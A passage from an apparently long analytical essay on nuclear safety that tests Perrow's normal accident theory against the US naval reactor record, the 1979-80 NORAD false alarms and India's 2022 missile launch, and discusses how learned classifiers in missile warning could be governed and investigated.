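Naval reactors are probably the strongest counterexample to Perrow's theory. He classed nuclear power plants as complex and tightly coupled, and the US Navy runs about as many reactors as American electricity companies do, on warships that may have to fight. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the office responsible for them, had 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024 and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. It reports that there has "never been a reactor accident". *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a Navy notice in The Canadian Record, gives a figure of more than 7,700 reactor-years in 2025.

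### What the record counts

The program does not formally define "reactor accident", but the Navy's reports show roughly what it means. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, explain that a naval reactor could release its radioactive material only if the fuel melted and the welded system around it also ruptured. They treat USS *Thresher* and USS *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in 1963 and 1968, as ships lost at sea, so a submarine can sink with everyone aboard without counting as a reactor accident.

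Small leaks do not count either. According to CBS News, the submarine USS *Houston* leaked slightly radioactive water from June 2006 to July 2008, including during nine Japanese port calls that the Navy had not mentioned at first. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the total was less than 9.3 microcuries. That is under half a percent of the Navy's stated ceiling of 2,000 microcuries for its yearly releases near shore, so the leak posed no real danger. The failure to detect it is more interesting, because the leak lasted two years in an organization that looks for this kind of fault.

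With no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years, the Navy's true accident rate is below one per 2,500 reactor-years, with 95 percent confidence. At that upper limit, 97 reactors would still have an accident about every 26 years. Civilian power stations have had three major meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the civilian rate, the Navy would have had about one accident by now on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. The accident count alone cannot show that naval reactors are safer than civilian ones, so the case for high-reliability theory also depends on how the Navy runs them.

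### Rickover's organization

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, led the program from 1948 until 1982. He chose its officers himself, and his successors still do. The current director, William Houston, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of candidates (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

Rickover insisted that operators understand why a reactor behaves as it does, as well as how to respond. Officers and enlisted sailors spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor, either ashore or on a moored ship. They must then qualify again on the ship they join. Officers also take a course at the program's headquarters before commanding a nuclear-powered ship.

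One office is responsible for the reactors from research and design to operation and disposal, whereas most government programs split this work among offices that can blame one another. Its headquarters makes all the major technical decisions, and its representatives watch the laboratories and shipyards. The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to face the consequences of many of his decisions.

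The reactor designs are conservative. Rickover developed two kinds of reactor, one cooled by pressurized water and one by liquid metal, and sent both to sea in the 1950s. The liquid-metal reactor worked, but pressurized water proved better in practice, and every later American nuclear warship has used it. The program also built full-sized prototypes on land, where engineers could find faults before a crew depended on the reactor.

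In a 1995 article, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender used the culture of nuclear submarines to answer Perrow. They argued that a strong shared culture, working alongside formal rules, can make a high-risk system highly reliable. If they are right, submarines avoid part of Perrow's dilemma, because a crew can follow strict central procedures and still think about whether those procedures suit the situation. But Rickover changed the culture and the machinery together, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

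### *Thresher*, SUBSAFE and NASA

*Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought it most likely that a pipe joint had failed in the engine room and that spray had reached electrical equipment. The reactor then shut down, so the submarine lost the propulsion it needed to climb, and ice blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Later analysts have disputed parts of this sequence. If the sequence is broadly right, a shutdown that protected the reactor helped to sink the ship, and the loss comes close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident.

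Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a certification program meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding (Eccles, 2014, *A Culture of Safety*). Inspectors keep evidence of the work on each critical part for the life of the submarine. The Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed the new certification.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed the work. Better steel and welding must explain some of the improvement, but it is large and began when SUBSAFE did.

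The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) used both Navy programs as a standard for judging NASA after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

The board thought the most important difference was who could relax a safety requirement. In the Navy, engineers with their own authority and funding set the technical requirements and decided on exceptions. At NASA, the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule also controlled its engineering and safety. Naval Reactors, the Navy's propulsion program, also encouraged dissent. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, the program's managers had to criticize it themselves. The program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about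 the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, while NASA made little use of its own accidents in training new engineers.

According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a joint NASA and Navy team began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, six months before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. NASA had apparently not yet adopted the program's practices when the accident happened.

The Berkeley researchers had no troubled organization to compare with the successful ones, and this comparison supplies one for high-reliability theory. But the board already knew which organization had just had an accident, and NASA was flying a vehicle that had spent only about three years in orbit. The board also sided only partly with high-reliability theory. It agreed with Perrow that extra layers of protection can create new interactions, and it doubted that any organization with such technology could avoid accidents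 indefinitely.

### Reactors, ships and weapons

Reactor safety, ship safety and control of nuclear weapons are separate achievements. The main failures, including those of other navies, affected them differently.

| Event | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| *K-19* (Soviet), 1961 | Reactor lost coolant; radiation killed eight men within weeks | Reactor |
| *Thresher* (US), 1963 | Sank in a deep dive; 129 died | Ship |
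| *Scorpion* (US), 1968 | Sank with 99 men and two nuclear torpedoes; cause unknown | Ship |
| *K-431* (Soviet), 1985 | Reactor exploded during refuelling; ten died | Reactor |
| *K-219* (Soviet), 1986 | Explosion in a missile tube; sank with its nuclear missiles | Missile, then ship |
| *Kursk* (Russian), 2000 | Conventional torpedo exploded; 118 died | Torpedo, then ship |
| HMS *Vanguard* (British) and *Le Triomphant* (French), 2009 | Collided under water | Ship |
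| USS *Connecticut* (US), 2021 | Struck an underwater mountain; 11 injured | Ship |

The Soviet accidents support the high-reliability argument because they show that a naval reactor can kill its crew, so the American record is more than luck with a machine that is easy to run safely. However, hurried construction and different designs contributed to the Soviet record, along with differences in training and culture. *K-19*, for example, went to sea without a backup cooling system, and its crew had to improvise one.

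The accident on *K-219* supports Perrow's argument. The submarine's missiles and reactors had no planned connection, but they shared a hull, and an explosion in a missile tube led to fire and flooding that left the crew unable to shut down a reactor from its controls. A sailor, Sergei Preminin, lowered the control rods by hand and died in the reactor compartment.

The 2009 collision between *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant* is an even purer case. Both submarines carried nuclear missiles and were built to be almost impossible to hear. Neither government has disclosed a fault in its submarine. It seems that each was too quiet for the other to detect and avoid, and it is not obvious that any amount of discipline aboard either vessel would have helped.

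Navy investigators found that the grounding of *Connecticut* was preventable and blamed poor navigation planning, errors by the watch team and weak risk management. The reactor was unharmed. Culture alone does not easily explain the reactor record, since officers from the same training system, on the same submarine, were excellent at running the reactor but careless at navigating. Reliability seems to be specific to tasks that an organization has worked on for a long time.

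A different office, Strategic Systems Programs, controls the weapons under different standards. Its director, Wolfe (2026), told Congress that the Trident II missile had completed 197 successful flight tests and that the Navy strictly follows the safety standards for the nuclear weapons in its custody. The tests are evidence that the missile will work when a crew fires it, but they don't measure how well the Navy prevents a launch that nobody should have ordered. No American submarine has ever made such a launch, although until the late 1990s a crew could fire without a code from outside the vessel. This record suggests that the crews are reliable, but even a perfectly reliable crew would promptly carry out a valid order based on a false warning.

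### How complex and how tightly coupled?

The program's description of its reactors gives some support to Perrow. It calls them "small and relatively uncomplicated" and says they can tolerate changes in operation without immediate action by the crew. In Perrow's terms, the designers reduced interactive complexity and loosened the coupling. Admiral Houston nevertheless called naval nuclear propulsion "an incredibly complex and unforgiving technology" in his 2026 statement. The two descriptions are compatible if the difficulty lies in engineering a reactor that is simple to run. The Navy's record would then partly support Perrow's advice about design.

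A submarine as a whole is harder to simplify than its reactor. It holds a reactor, explosives, batteries and people in one hull, and the surrounding water leaves little time to correct a leak. The whole submarine resembles the warning chain more closely than the reactor does, and its accident record is correspondingly worse than the reactor's.

The warning chain also lacks several things that make a reactor manageable. Reactor operators can measure temperature and pressure in the machine they control, and they can shut it down, though this impairs the ship. Their instruments measure a physical process rather than the actions of an adversary who may try to deceive them. Reactors also run every day, so people usually find out when a prediction about them is wrong.

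### A closed community with money

A sceptic can reply that the nuclear navy is too unusual to show much about other organizations. It selects its people strictly, keeps many of them for life and can order them to study. The crew also lives beside the reactor and depends on it for air and water, so an operator who neglects safety endangers himself. The program's two main laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people, or about 80 for every reactor in service. The *Columbia* board found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures", which is true of few organizations' safety programs.

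This is a good objection to copying the Navy's methods in a chemical plant. It applies less to nuclear command, which is also a closed military community with a large budget and strict discipline. A command with Rickover's powers might have bought the separate test computer that NORAD's officers had asked for before the false alarm of 1979.

The people who build learned components are much less like submariners. A commercial engineer may leave after two years, and the company has other customers. Its engineers would not be at the warning display when it failed. A command could station some of them there, as the Navy stations representatives in shipyards, but it could not easily offer them a career like a submariner's.

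### Which practices could govern a learned component

A command could apply some of the Navy's practices for managing reactors to a missile-warning classifier with little change, but others depend on properties that the classifier does not have.

| Navy practice | Equivalent for the classifier | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| One office from design to disposal | One owner for data, training, tests, updates and retirement | A supplier may not reveal how it trained the underlying model |
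| A recorded reason for every technical requirement | Reasons for each dataset, test and alert threshold | Nobody can give a reason for each number inside the model |
| Independent control of exceptions | Engineers outside the project can block a release | They need the skill and data to test it themselves |
| Limits on a submarine until it is certified | New versions run silently beside the old one | The trial contains no real attack |
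| Examination of used reactor cores | Compare old scores with what each event turned out to be | Works only for events that have occurred |
| Operators who know why the plant behaves as it does | Crews study the model's known failures | No crew can fully understand a large network |

The first four rows mainly concern authority and records, and a command could adopt them before it bought any AI. A single owner would be especially useful. *Machine Failing* cites research on military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. A warning command that receives a finished product from a contractor has missed the chance to take part in most of those decisions.

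The last two rows are harder because they depend on a stable machine and long experience with it. The Navy recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines with reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. The cores still worked as intended because neither uranium nor the submarines' requirements had changed much. A classifier stored for that long would still produce the same scores, but other countries would have built new missiles in the meantime. Its owners therefore have to keep changing it, and each change makes some of their operating experience obsolete.

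*Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) studied American and Russian attack submarines and credited the US Navy with a "platform strategy", in which engineers improve one module at a time and leave the rest of the design alone. This strategy could suit a classifier if engineers can specify everything the rest of the system needs from it. For a pump, they can specify the flow and pressure it has to deliver. But a new classifier can deliver scores in the right format, with the same average accuracy, and still make its mistakes on different events. The modules around it would then have to handle different errors, even though the specification had not changed.

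Naval Reactors' practice also conflicts with *Machine Failing* on pace. Naval Reactors settles its requirements early and tests them for years. *Machine Failing* accepts that this can suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict, but for software it recommends frequent revisions with users involved throughout, since they discover problems that designers did not imagine. A warning command probably needs quick revisions in a laboratory with serving officers, and slow, infrequent releases into the live system.

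A speaker from Strategic Systems Programs, the Navy's missile office, said in remarks published by the Naval Submarine League that the office did well "with the familiar" but found new endeavors more challenging. The speaker also warned against trusting a good record, noting that the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had won recognition for safety just before it exploded.

Public statements only partly describe how submarines use AI. Admiral Houston told the Senate that his workforce keeps a "human-in-the-loop" while using advanced equipment and software, but he did not describe a learned component controlling a reactor. In December 2023 the defense ministers of the United States, Britain and Australia announced that they would use shared AI algorithms to process sonar data on P-8A patrol aircraft, which hunt submarines. Similar software aboard a submarine would affect the ship's safety by helping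 the crew identify and avoid other vessels, but the reactor record would be poor evidence of how well a crew could manage the software's errors.

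## Barriers to learning from nuclear near misses

A nuclear command has to learn from near misses because it cannot learn from disasters the way the Navy's carrier crews partly did. Someone must notice that something went wrong and report it honestly to people who can act. Investigators must then find the real cause, and the organization must make a change and later check that it worked. If any of these steps fails, the hazard can remain.

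Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes several barriers to learning from near misses. A false alarm that ends harmlessly is ambiguous, because it may show that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work. People who fear blame have a reason to hide mistakes or attribute them to someone junior, so reports are often incomplete or wrong. Secrecy keeps even the good reports from people who could use them. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a good case for studying these barriers because outside investigators examined the incidents and the Air Force had money to fix the problems they found.

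### Counting the alarms

Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences that duty officers held at each level of seriousness.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences, which dealt with changes to the sensors and signals that did not look threatening, rose from about 4 a day to 12. The senators gave no reason for the increase.

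All the routine conferences began with something a sensor had detected or with a change to a sensor. Computers and communication lines could also produce false data on their own, and this kind of fault twice sent bomber crews to their aircraft. NORAD had exact figures for harmless heat signals but kept no records of these faults before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year.

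Official lists differ even on the most serious events. GAO counted five threat assessment conferences, while the senators counted four. GAO's total includes one on 6 June 1980, but the Department of Defense memorandum Harold Brown sent President Carter after that alarm mentions only a missile display conference, which supports the senators' count.

Brown's memorandum also describes the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980, when a display at the Pentagon's alternate command center showed 9,000 missiles. The same component failed again six days later, before anyone had found the fault. The public did not learn of the May alarm until the National Security Archive published the memorandum in 2012. Brown had promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but make repairs with as little publicity as possible.

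### Test data again, March 1980

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data was again mistaken for real data on two consecutive days in March 1980, four months after the false alarm of November 1979. On 5 March, engineers were running simulated missiles through a new radar not yet in service, and its computer treated one as real. On 6 March, during a test of NORAD's computers, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia let test data through.

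As precautions, NORAD had a general monitor each test and gave everyone involved in the second 72 hours' notice. No forces reacted, but NORAD had only learned to contain this kind of error, not yet to prevent it.

Two memoranda written on 7 March differ on who caused the second error. The Joint Chiefs' draft blamed the operator in Australia for putting the switch in the wrong position. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had given the station the wrong order. Training the Australian crew would not correct a bad order from Colorado, yet staff advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to shelve the draft, partly because they thought it added nothing to Perry's account.

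### Quick repairs

NORAD and Strategic Air Command repaired most of the specific weaknesses within about a year.

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on its live warning computers | A separate test center, at a cost of $16 million |
| Line checks had the same format as attack warnings | A different format for line checks |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages; only its commander releases warnings |
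| Software made too few checks on outgoing messages | Programs that compare each message with the data that went into it |
| Strategic Air Command alerted bomber crews at any sign of attack | Under most conditions, its duty officer first compares NORAD's warning with direct sensor data |

These are good repairs by Perrow's standards. The first two removed unnecessary connections, and the last gave the duty officer a reason to pause. The test center also shows how much priority matters. Officials had refused to fund a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but afterwards they finished in under two months an approval process that normally took 12 to 18 months, and the center opened in September 1980.

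After the alarm of 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software as a temporary repair, but its officers lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

Sagan argued that defense officials preferred to blame cheap chips and careless individuals rather than the organization. Investigators did study the chip closely. Texas Instruments (its maker), Ford Aerospace, a laboratory in Boulder and chemists at the Air Force Academy each examined whether tarnish had made it fail, and all four concluded that it had not. But Sagan's criticism is only partly fair, because every repair in the table changed the system's design or procedures rather than replacing the chip.

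### Slow repairs

The underlying problems lasted much longer. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO found that the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to process data as it arrived. As a result, NORAD had postponed 49 requirements for the warning system. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for managing warning equipment, and Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to take charge of it. They also wanted the command that assessed an attack to remain separate from the one that would respond.

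The senators and the auditors disagreed about why the equipment was so old. Hart and Goldwater blamed federal purchasing rules, which treated warning computers like those used for payrolls. GAO found no evidence for this and blamed divided management and the requirement to use standard computers. Jack Brooks, the congressman who requested GAO's inquiry, had an obvious interest in the answer, because the 1965 law behind the purchasing rules was named after him. He told GAO that the allegation disturbed him. But GAO had reached much the same diagnosis in 1978, so there is little reason to think that he influenced its conclusion.

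Four years later, GAO's head, Bowsher (1985), told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had addressed the faults behind the earlier alarms but that "false events have not stopped". NORAD and the three other main command centers still processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized this problem in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences.

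Electrical power was another old problem. If the commercial supply failed, NORAD's computers could be without power for five or six minutes, about as long as officers had taken to assess the 1979 alarm. GAO had raised the issue in the 1970s, but the Air Force did not expect to finish installing an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985.

Congress also had trouble checking whether the reforms were working. In 1982, a House committee recommended quarterly progress reports. Defense officials replied that this was "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher found no evidence that they were sending any.

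The Pentagon had promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by 1985 it did not expect new ones before 1992. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of work, no phase of the five modernization programs was in operation. In 1991 GAO reported that the replacement would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress. The Air Force had also postponed some requirements to meet its near-term budget and schedule.

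The quick repairs nevertheless seem to have helped. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not cause alerts. One would expect this if officers had become better at checking warnings against the sensor data.

### Near misses as proof of safety

In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied how people judge near misses. Participants evaluated the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. When luck saved the mission, participants' ratings of the manager were much closer to those given for success than to those given for failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars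 rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier missions had survived similar storms were more willing to take the risk.

In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin also found that people took fewer precautions if the description of a near miss emphasized that they had escaped, and more if it emphasized how close the disaster had come.

Official accounts of the 1980 alarms differ. Hart and Goldwater emphasized that the total system had worked, while GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such events were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

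Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices and had far less training and responsibility than duty officers. It is also reasonable to gain some confidence from a near miss that a safeguard stopped as intended, but it is a mistake to gain the same confidence from one stopped by luck, such as the mismatched displays of June 1980.

### India's accidental launch in 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed country. The missile had no warhead and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometers inside Pakistan, without killing anyone. Pakistan's military announced the incursion the next day. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, when its defense ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

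Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India investigated alone. In August, the Indian Air Force said that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. One of them went to court, arguing that he had been trained for maintenance but not operations. Whether or not he was right, an investigation that stops at individual errors does not explain why the procedures and equipment allowed a few people's mistakes to launch a missile. India has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it has corrected those weaknesses.

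The delay in telling Pakistan about the launch was also dangerous. India and Pakistan had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but the launch took place in peacetime, and Pakistan could have responded differently to the same delay during a crisis.

### What a clean record proves

The United States and the Soviet Union have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and about 77 years have passed without an accidental nuclear war. Suppose that the probability of such a war is the same number *p* every year and that the years are independent. The probability of 77 years without one is then

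(1 − *p*)⁷⁷

The chance of 77 years without an accidental war falls to 5 percent when the yearly risk, *p*, is about 0.038. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 3/77, or about 4 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk above 4 percent, but it does little to distinguish between lower risks. The chance of such a record would be 46 percent if the yearly risk were 1 percent, and 93 percent if it were 0.1 percent. Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one accidental war would be 54 percent at the higher of these risks and 7 percent at the lower.

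Four percent is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the assumptions behind it are unrealistic. October 1962 was much more dangerous than an ordinary month, and the forces of 1950 were very different from today's. Counting only years that resemble the present would shorten the record and raise the bound. If a command installed a new warning system and ran it for five years without a disaster, the same calculation would rule out only yearly risks above 45 percent. Nobody would think the risk was that high, but the evidence for a lower figure would have to come from tests, analysis and near misses.

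Near misses provide more data, but mostly about the early stages of a warning. Four events reached a threat assessment conference in 1979 and early 1980, and none went on to a missile attack conference. This is a very small sample. Even if each event had a 50 percent chance of reaching that stage, there would be a 6 percent chance that none did.

### What AI makes harder to learn

NORAD's commander reported on the November 1979 alarm after a four-month investigation. If developers updated a learned warning classifier every three months, the version that failed would be replaced before such an investigation ended. The command could keep a copy of every version, but investigators would still have to show that their findings about the old version applied to its replacement.

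Investigators might also struggle to explain why a classifier gave a wrong score. They could change parts of the input and see how the score moved, which would show what the classifier had responded to. To find out why it had learned that response, they would need the training data, which a contractor might hold and regard as a trade secret. The contractor would also have a commercial reason to blame the sensor or the officers. A command would need to secure access to the data before buying the classifier, when it had the most bargaining power.

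Alarms that software discards are a more basic problem. If a classifier had removed 95 percent of the signals behind the routine conferences of early 1980, officers would have held fewer than one a day instead of 12. But a conference leaves a record that people examined a signal and reached a judgement. When a classifier wrongly discards a signal and nothing bad follows, there may be no near miss for anyone to report.

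A command could review a sample of what the classifier discarded, but rare errors are easy to miss. Suppose the classifier discards 100,000 signals a year, including 100 it should have kept. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one of these errors on average and none 37 percent of the time. Reviewers could find more by concentrating on signals that scored just below the threshold or that another sensor had reported differently. They could also check whether the classifier had kept the signals from known space launches and missile tests. These happen often enough to test the classifier regularly on real rockets, although not on an attack.

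### What AI makes easier to learn

Learned software can also make an investigation much easier. In June 1980, NORAD caused a second alert by using its live computers to search for a fault. Engineers could run a saved copy of a classifier on a separate machine, where a false alarm would alert nobody. They could also normally repeat its error as often as they liked, which NORAD could not do with the 1979 failure or the suspect chip.

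Engineers could also test each new version of the model on every recorded near miss before release. They would need to keep some of these cases out of the training data, because a model trained on all of them might pass without having improved on anything else.

Replaying a near miss works only if the logs contain the raw sensor data, the versions of all the connected software and what each officer saw. Even then, replay cannot reproduce the officers' state of mind or show how an adversary would have reacted. Learned components could make a recorded software error easier to diagnose, but filtering could make other errors harder to notice.

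### Reviews, databases and agreements

The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized nuclear use. Such reviews have been rare. Jeane Kirkpatrick led a US review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another about 30 years later, in December 2021. A classifier updated quarterly would have gone through about 120 versions in that time.

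In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to hold reviews that account for AI. She argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The first assumption was already doubtful in 1979, but the third is a newer problem because tests of a warning classifier depend on simulated attacks.

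A fail-safe review could trace how AI influences nuclear decisions through intelligence reports and other systems outside nuclear command, which a test of one component would miss. But the software changes too quickly for a review every few decades. A government could require a smaller review after every major model change or serious near miss. Someone would also have to check that the command followed the recommendations, since the Pentagon apparently never sent the progress reports that Congress wanted in the 1980s.

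Incident databases can collect events between reviews. American pilots report safety problems to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A nuclear command could set up a classified equivalent under an independent body whose staff had security clearances. Public databases of AI incidents could not replace it, because they rely largely on news reports. A nuclear database would grow slowly if it held only false alarms, so it should also include disagreements between officers and software, and signals that the software wrongly discarded.

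Sharing such information with a rival is much harder. Horowitz suggests that his proposed agreement on incidents with autonomous systems could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. An older precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, the two countries signed a further protocol in 1976 to update their hotline arrangements, which may have remained entirely secret for years.

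These agreements did not prevent a quarrel in November 1979. After American newspapers reported the false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter and called it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that top American leaders had not known about it at the time. The American government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", although Carter himself had complained that nobody had told him immediately. The Soviet government answered that the reply was unsatisfactory.

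Governments might more readily accept a narrower duty to tell a rival, within minutes, that a launch or alert it could observe was a mistake. They would not have to explain the cause. India could have sent Pakistan such a message on 9 March 2022 without revealing how its missile worked.

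## Objections to both theories from safety engineering and software research

After 77 years without an accidental nuclear war, Perrow's followers can argue that the accident is still to come, and if it happened, they would count it as confirmation. Some safety researchers therefore doubt that any evidence could prove Perrow wrong. High-reliability theorists can credit the same 77 years to good management. Engineers and software researchers object that both groups look for the causes of accidents in the wrong place or too late.

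### Whether anyone could refute Perrow

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons why the theory seems unfalsifiable. A safe record never rules out a future accident, and an analyst can define the system so that an event counts as a normal accident or doesn't. The Thule crash shows how much the definition matters. If the system is only the bomber, the fire on board is easy to explain. If the system also includes the radar that the bomber was watching, the crash exposed a dangerous link that nobody had planned.

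Perrow acknowledged a related problem in a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, where he said he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, his chart could not explain accident rates, because he had used them to draw it.

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes a broader attack, arguing that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little to policymakers. He adds that attempts to improve it with ideas about power and interest groups replace it with a different theory. Sagan's version seems open to this criticism because it relies heavily on budgets, careers and blame. In a later article, *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins wrote that normal accident theory "fails to explain any real accident".

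That claim goes too far if the Moorestown false alarm of 1962 happened as Sagan describes it. Hopkins's complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Perrow lists eight indicators of complexity but gives no rule for combining them, so two analysts could rate the same warning center differently without either being wrong.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that Perrow's ratings also fit the accident record poorly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that airliners, which Perrow put in his most dangerous group, have very few accidents, while mining, which he rated lower, has many. They also cite chemical plants as a dangerous kind of manufacturing, but Perrow classed those with nuclear power, so this example supports him. The mismatch arises partly because Perrow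 rated how failures might spread rather than how much energy or poison they could release. For example, a teddy-bear factory could have a very complex production process and still hurt nobody.

Perrow's defenders can reply that a theory about tendencies is testable even if no single case refutes it. Researchers could score many designs for complexity and coupling before seeing the accident records, then compare the scores with how often interaction accidents occurred among systems that handle similar hazards. If the complex, tightly coupled designs had no more of these accidents than the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

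*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found very few tests of normal accident theory since 1984 and added one. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf treats scarce resources as a source of tight coupling, because managers who cut budgets also reduce slack. A high-reliability theorist could explain the link equally well, since a refinery short of money may also cut training and maintenance.

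In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) defends the theory's narrow scope, replying to Hopkins that Perrow identified a small class of accidents that nobody can prevent, and that other theories can explain the rest. He notes that critics rarely deny that such accidents exist and mostly dispute how common they are. This is a good defense of the concept, but a command choosing between two warning systems needs to know how common the accidents would be in each. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory, even if it is a truism, because people keep building systems as though it were false.

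### Working parts in an unsafe system

Leveson's main objection to both theories is that accidents can happen without any component failing. Perrow defines accidents as the result of failures, and high-reliability theorists tend to assume that reliable people and parts will produce a safe system. Leveson's favorite counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999 even though its legs, engines and software had all met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals in the landing sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but under the requirements given to the programmers, such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the lander crashed.

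In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it produces its chemicals consistently while poisoning its neighbors. Similarly, a perfectly reliable communication line in a warning center would transmit a false alarm just as it would a true one.

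Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the practices of aircraft carriers and air traffic control will work elsewhere. The organizations the Berkeley group studied understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly, and could usually postpone a risky operation in peacetime. A warning command that used a frequently updated classifier would have none of these advantages.

People close to the danger also don't always know enough to act safely. A pilot who sees a hazard on the runway should abandon the landing, but some pilots who did so nearly hit aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Better judgement could not have solved this problem, because the pilots could not see the whole pattern of traffic. Airports had to change their procedures or layouts. Similarly, a warning officer who holds back a doubtful report might not know that another command has begun to act on an earlier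 one.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a controller, which may be a person or a program, sends instructions to a process and receives feedback about the results. The controller chooses each instruction using a model of the process's current state, such as a person's mental picture or a few values stored in software. Accidents often happen when this model no longer matches reality, as when the lander's software recorded a landing while the craft was still in the air.

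Control loops also connect the levels of an organization. Congress sets rules for a department, the department sets requirements for a contractor, and reports travel back up. An accident can begin at any level if the controls are too weak or the reports are wrong. Leveson therefore asks which limits on behavior would have kept the whole system safe, and why nobody enforced them.

Her method for finding hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw the control loops that could cause or stop them. For each instruction, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, send it at the wrong time or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and change the design or procedures to prevent it.

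The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its missile defense system might launch an interceptor by mistake. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) illustrates the analysis with a fictional system of the same kind. That system's "Fire Enable" instruction makes a launch station ready to accept a target. The instruction is dangerous when there is no real threat, so the software sends it only if an operator has authorized firing and the system has at least one active track.

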